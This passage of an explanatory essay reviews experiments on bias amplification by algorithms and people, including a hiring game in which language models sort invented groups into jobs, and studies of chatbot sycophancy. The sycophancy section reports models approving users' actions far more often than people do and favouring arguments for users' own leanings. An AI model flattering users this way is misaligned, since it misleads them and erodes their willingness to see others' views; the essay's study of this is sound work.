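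The obvious remedy is to train on better answers. Where those don't exist, a developer can have the model output a probability instead of a label. In the invented example, it would estimate that 60 percent of people would call a hard set sad, which repeats the human bias without enlarging it. The exaggeration comes from rounding 60 percent up to "sad", and similar rounding occurs when the number from a hiring tool or risk score is turned into a yes or no.

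### Learning from an accurate algorithm

In another experiment, 120 people watched displays of moving dots and estimated the percentage moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms, for 30 displays each. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made errors of a similar size in random directions. Participants again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

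The biased algorithm raised people's estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and by 3.6 points in a separate follow-up. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one had, although the measured effects were equally strong.

So people can learn accuracy from a machine as well as bias. But these participants had no overall bias at the start, so the experiment can't show that an accurate model removes existing bias. The researchers could also program the model to give the right answer every time, which nobody can do for hiring decisions.

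Glickman and Sharot don't know how long a learned bias lasts. Their results weakly suggest that a bias learned over only 30 displays fades quickly once the source changes. The order of the algorithms varied, and many participants worked with the biased one first, yet people showed no significant bias while working with the other two.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes images from written descriptions. When researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold about 44 percent of those jobs. Participants looked at six faces, one man and one woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2 percent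 afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

This experiment is closer to real life than those using dots or sad faces, and a follow-up found the same thing. However, participants answered straight after seeing the pictures and may have treated them as information about who does the job. Equally unrepresentative photographs chosen by a picture editor might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

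### Stereotypes that start from nothing

In the face experiment, the loop began with a bias that people already had. But Bai, Griffiths and Fiske found in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* that people can form stereotypes even without biased data or real differences between groups.

In one experiment, 1,310 people made or watched hiring decisions for the mayor of an invented place called Toma City. There were 20 kinds of jobs, from doctor to garbage collector, presented one at a time. For each job, the person hiring chose between members of four invented groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, and then found out whether the choice had worked out. Participants who made their own choices earned more when those choices worked out. All four groups were equally likely to succeed at every job.

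Suppose 90 percent of people in every group would make good doctors, and a participant happens to hire one of the few Aimas who would not. She tries a Reku next, who does well, and she keeps hiring Rekus. This is a sensible way to earn money, since nine in ten succeed. But she never corrects her low opinion of Aimas because she has stopped hiring them, whereas if her opinion had been too high, hiring more of them would have corrected it. Employers and bail judges have the same problem, because they see results only for the people they hire or release.

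Participants who made their own choices sorted the groups into different jobs more than the mayor did in a comparison condition where he hired at random. They also came to see bigger differences between the groups in competence and trustworthiness than people who had only watched the mayor hire. They generalised from one job to others, so someone whose Reku custodians did well might go on to hire Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers.

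Simulated decision-makers with no group loyalties and no memory limits behaved similarly, which suggests that the situation causes this behavior more than any human failing does. Trying an unfamiliar group risks a worse result, because the familiar one is already doing well.

In a second experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues tested three ways of getting participants to try more groups. They paid a bonus for hiring from less-tried groups, made success rarer so that people kept looking, or made two of the four groups unavailable most of the time. All three made hiring more varied and, judging by the gap in the first experiment, removed between two-thirds and five-sixths of the sorting. They had weaker effects on what people thought of the groups. The participants were online workers, not managers, and an employer might well object to paying a bonus for diversity.

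### Language models in Toma City

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same hiring task over 40 rounds. They scored the results on an index where 2 means each group works only in its own type of job. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 choices never come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84, and the most advanced models averaged 1.39.

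Newer and larger models did worse, although they do better on standard tests of bias. According to Tech Brew, the newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw stronger conclusions from a few early results. This is plausible, since the same tendency helps a model learn a new task from a few examples.

The résumé audits described earlier could not detect this kind of bias, because in them the model judges each pair of candidates with no memory of earlier pairs. Averaging the results of many runs of the game might also miss it, because a model that shut Aimas out of medicine in one run and Wekis in the next would look fair on average. An employer whose hiring system remembered past results would in effect have only one run, so any bias would not cancel out. This is mostly a concern about future systems,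 because real employers take months to learn whether a hire was good.

Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes. Extra information about candidates helped more when it was relevant. In a version where models placed refugees in Canadian cities, adding both age and education cut the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for adding hair colour and tattoo shape.

A bonus for variety worked best. If n is the number of people already hired from a group for that type of job, the next one earns an extra

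bonus = 1 / (1 + n)

Over ten similar openings, a model that always hires from one group earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 points, while one that spreads the jobs over all four groups earns about 6.7. With this bonus, almost all the models apart from Gemini sorted the groups less than people given the same incentive, and less than random hiring would. The models were therefore more biased than people by default, but easier to correct.

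The bonus may not have changed what the models had inferred about each group, since a payment that large makes varied hiring worthwhile even for someone who thinks Aimas make poor doctors. Wu and colleagues also warn that the bonus can lower the overall success rate if groups really differ, for example in education.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

A conversation with a chatbot can form a much shorter loop, in which the user states an opinion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more confident. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60.

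United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false certainty. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot agrees with 80 percent of good ideas and 40 percent of bad ones. Each time it agrees, she should double the odds that her idea is good. If she starts at even odds, five agreements take her to 32 to 1, or 97 percent. But if the chatbot actually agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and her odds should have stayed even.

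In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that one exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that participants also became more convinced that they were right. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers think this is partly because sycophantic answers mention the other person's point of view less often.

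This suggests that a chatbot can act as an echo chamber for a single user. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot told to be sycophantic with one told not to be, which can't show whether using an ordinary chatbot is worse than using none. They raise a similar doubt about *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In that study, standard models had no effect on political opinions, and only models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them.

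Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment had a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. For example, if people who leaned towards giving little give $1 on average and those who leaned towards giving more give $5, the gap is $4.

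The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. The narrowing was significant in ten of the 30 tasks, and the gap widened in only one. When told to be more sycophantic, the chatbot narrowed the gap less, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

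This is probably because a biased adviser can still be informative. A ratio of 1.63 means about eight arguments in favour for every five against, and someone thinking alone may not come up with five objections to her own plan.

Participants also became more certain, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on matters of preference. Their accuracy on the factual questions rose by 0.12, so the extra confidence there was at least partly justified. The extra confidence on matters of preference can't be checked this way because those questions have no correct answer.

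This is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, because it covers so many decisions and includes people who used no AI. It doesn't show what happens in a quarrel with a partner, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add. It also doesn't compare a chatbot with a search engine or a frank friend, either of which might have provided more objections.

Its conversations were also short. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, included a three-week study and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If people confide in a chatbot instead of a friend, they may lose someone who would tell them they had behaved badly. They would lose less political variety, since trusted friends were the most politically segregated group in Gentzkow and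 Shapiro's figures.

### Can people amplify bias without a machine?

The arithmetic behind the face experiment also applies to groups of people. If 101 people vote on each of the hard sets, and each has a 60 percent chance of answering "sad", the majority will answer "sad" about 98 percent of the time. A hiring committee that settles close cases by majority vote could enlarge a small shared preference in the same way. Individual people did not enlarge a shared preference in Glickman and Sharot's human chain, but that chain was short and had no votes.

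Both people and models can therefore amplify bias, but models are more prone to it because they apply a learned tendency consistently and because people give more weight to answers they believe come from a machine. In Toma City, people and models made the same mistake, but models made it to a greater extent.

Accurate models can probably reduce some human bias, but the direct evidence is about accuracy in judging dots and answering factual questions, not the treatment of social groups. The best candidates are tasks where the truth eventually becomes known, such as medical diagnosis, because developers can train a model on what happened to patients instead of on doctors' opinions. A fair test would need a group of doctors who got the same practice and feedback without a model, since participants in the face task lost their initial bias before they saw any of the AI's answers.
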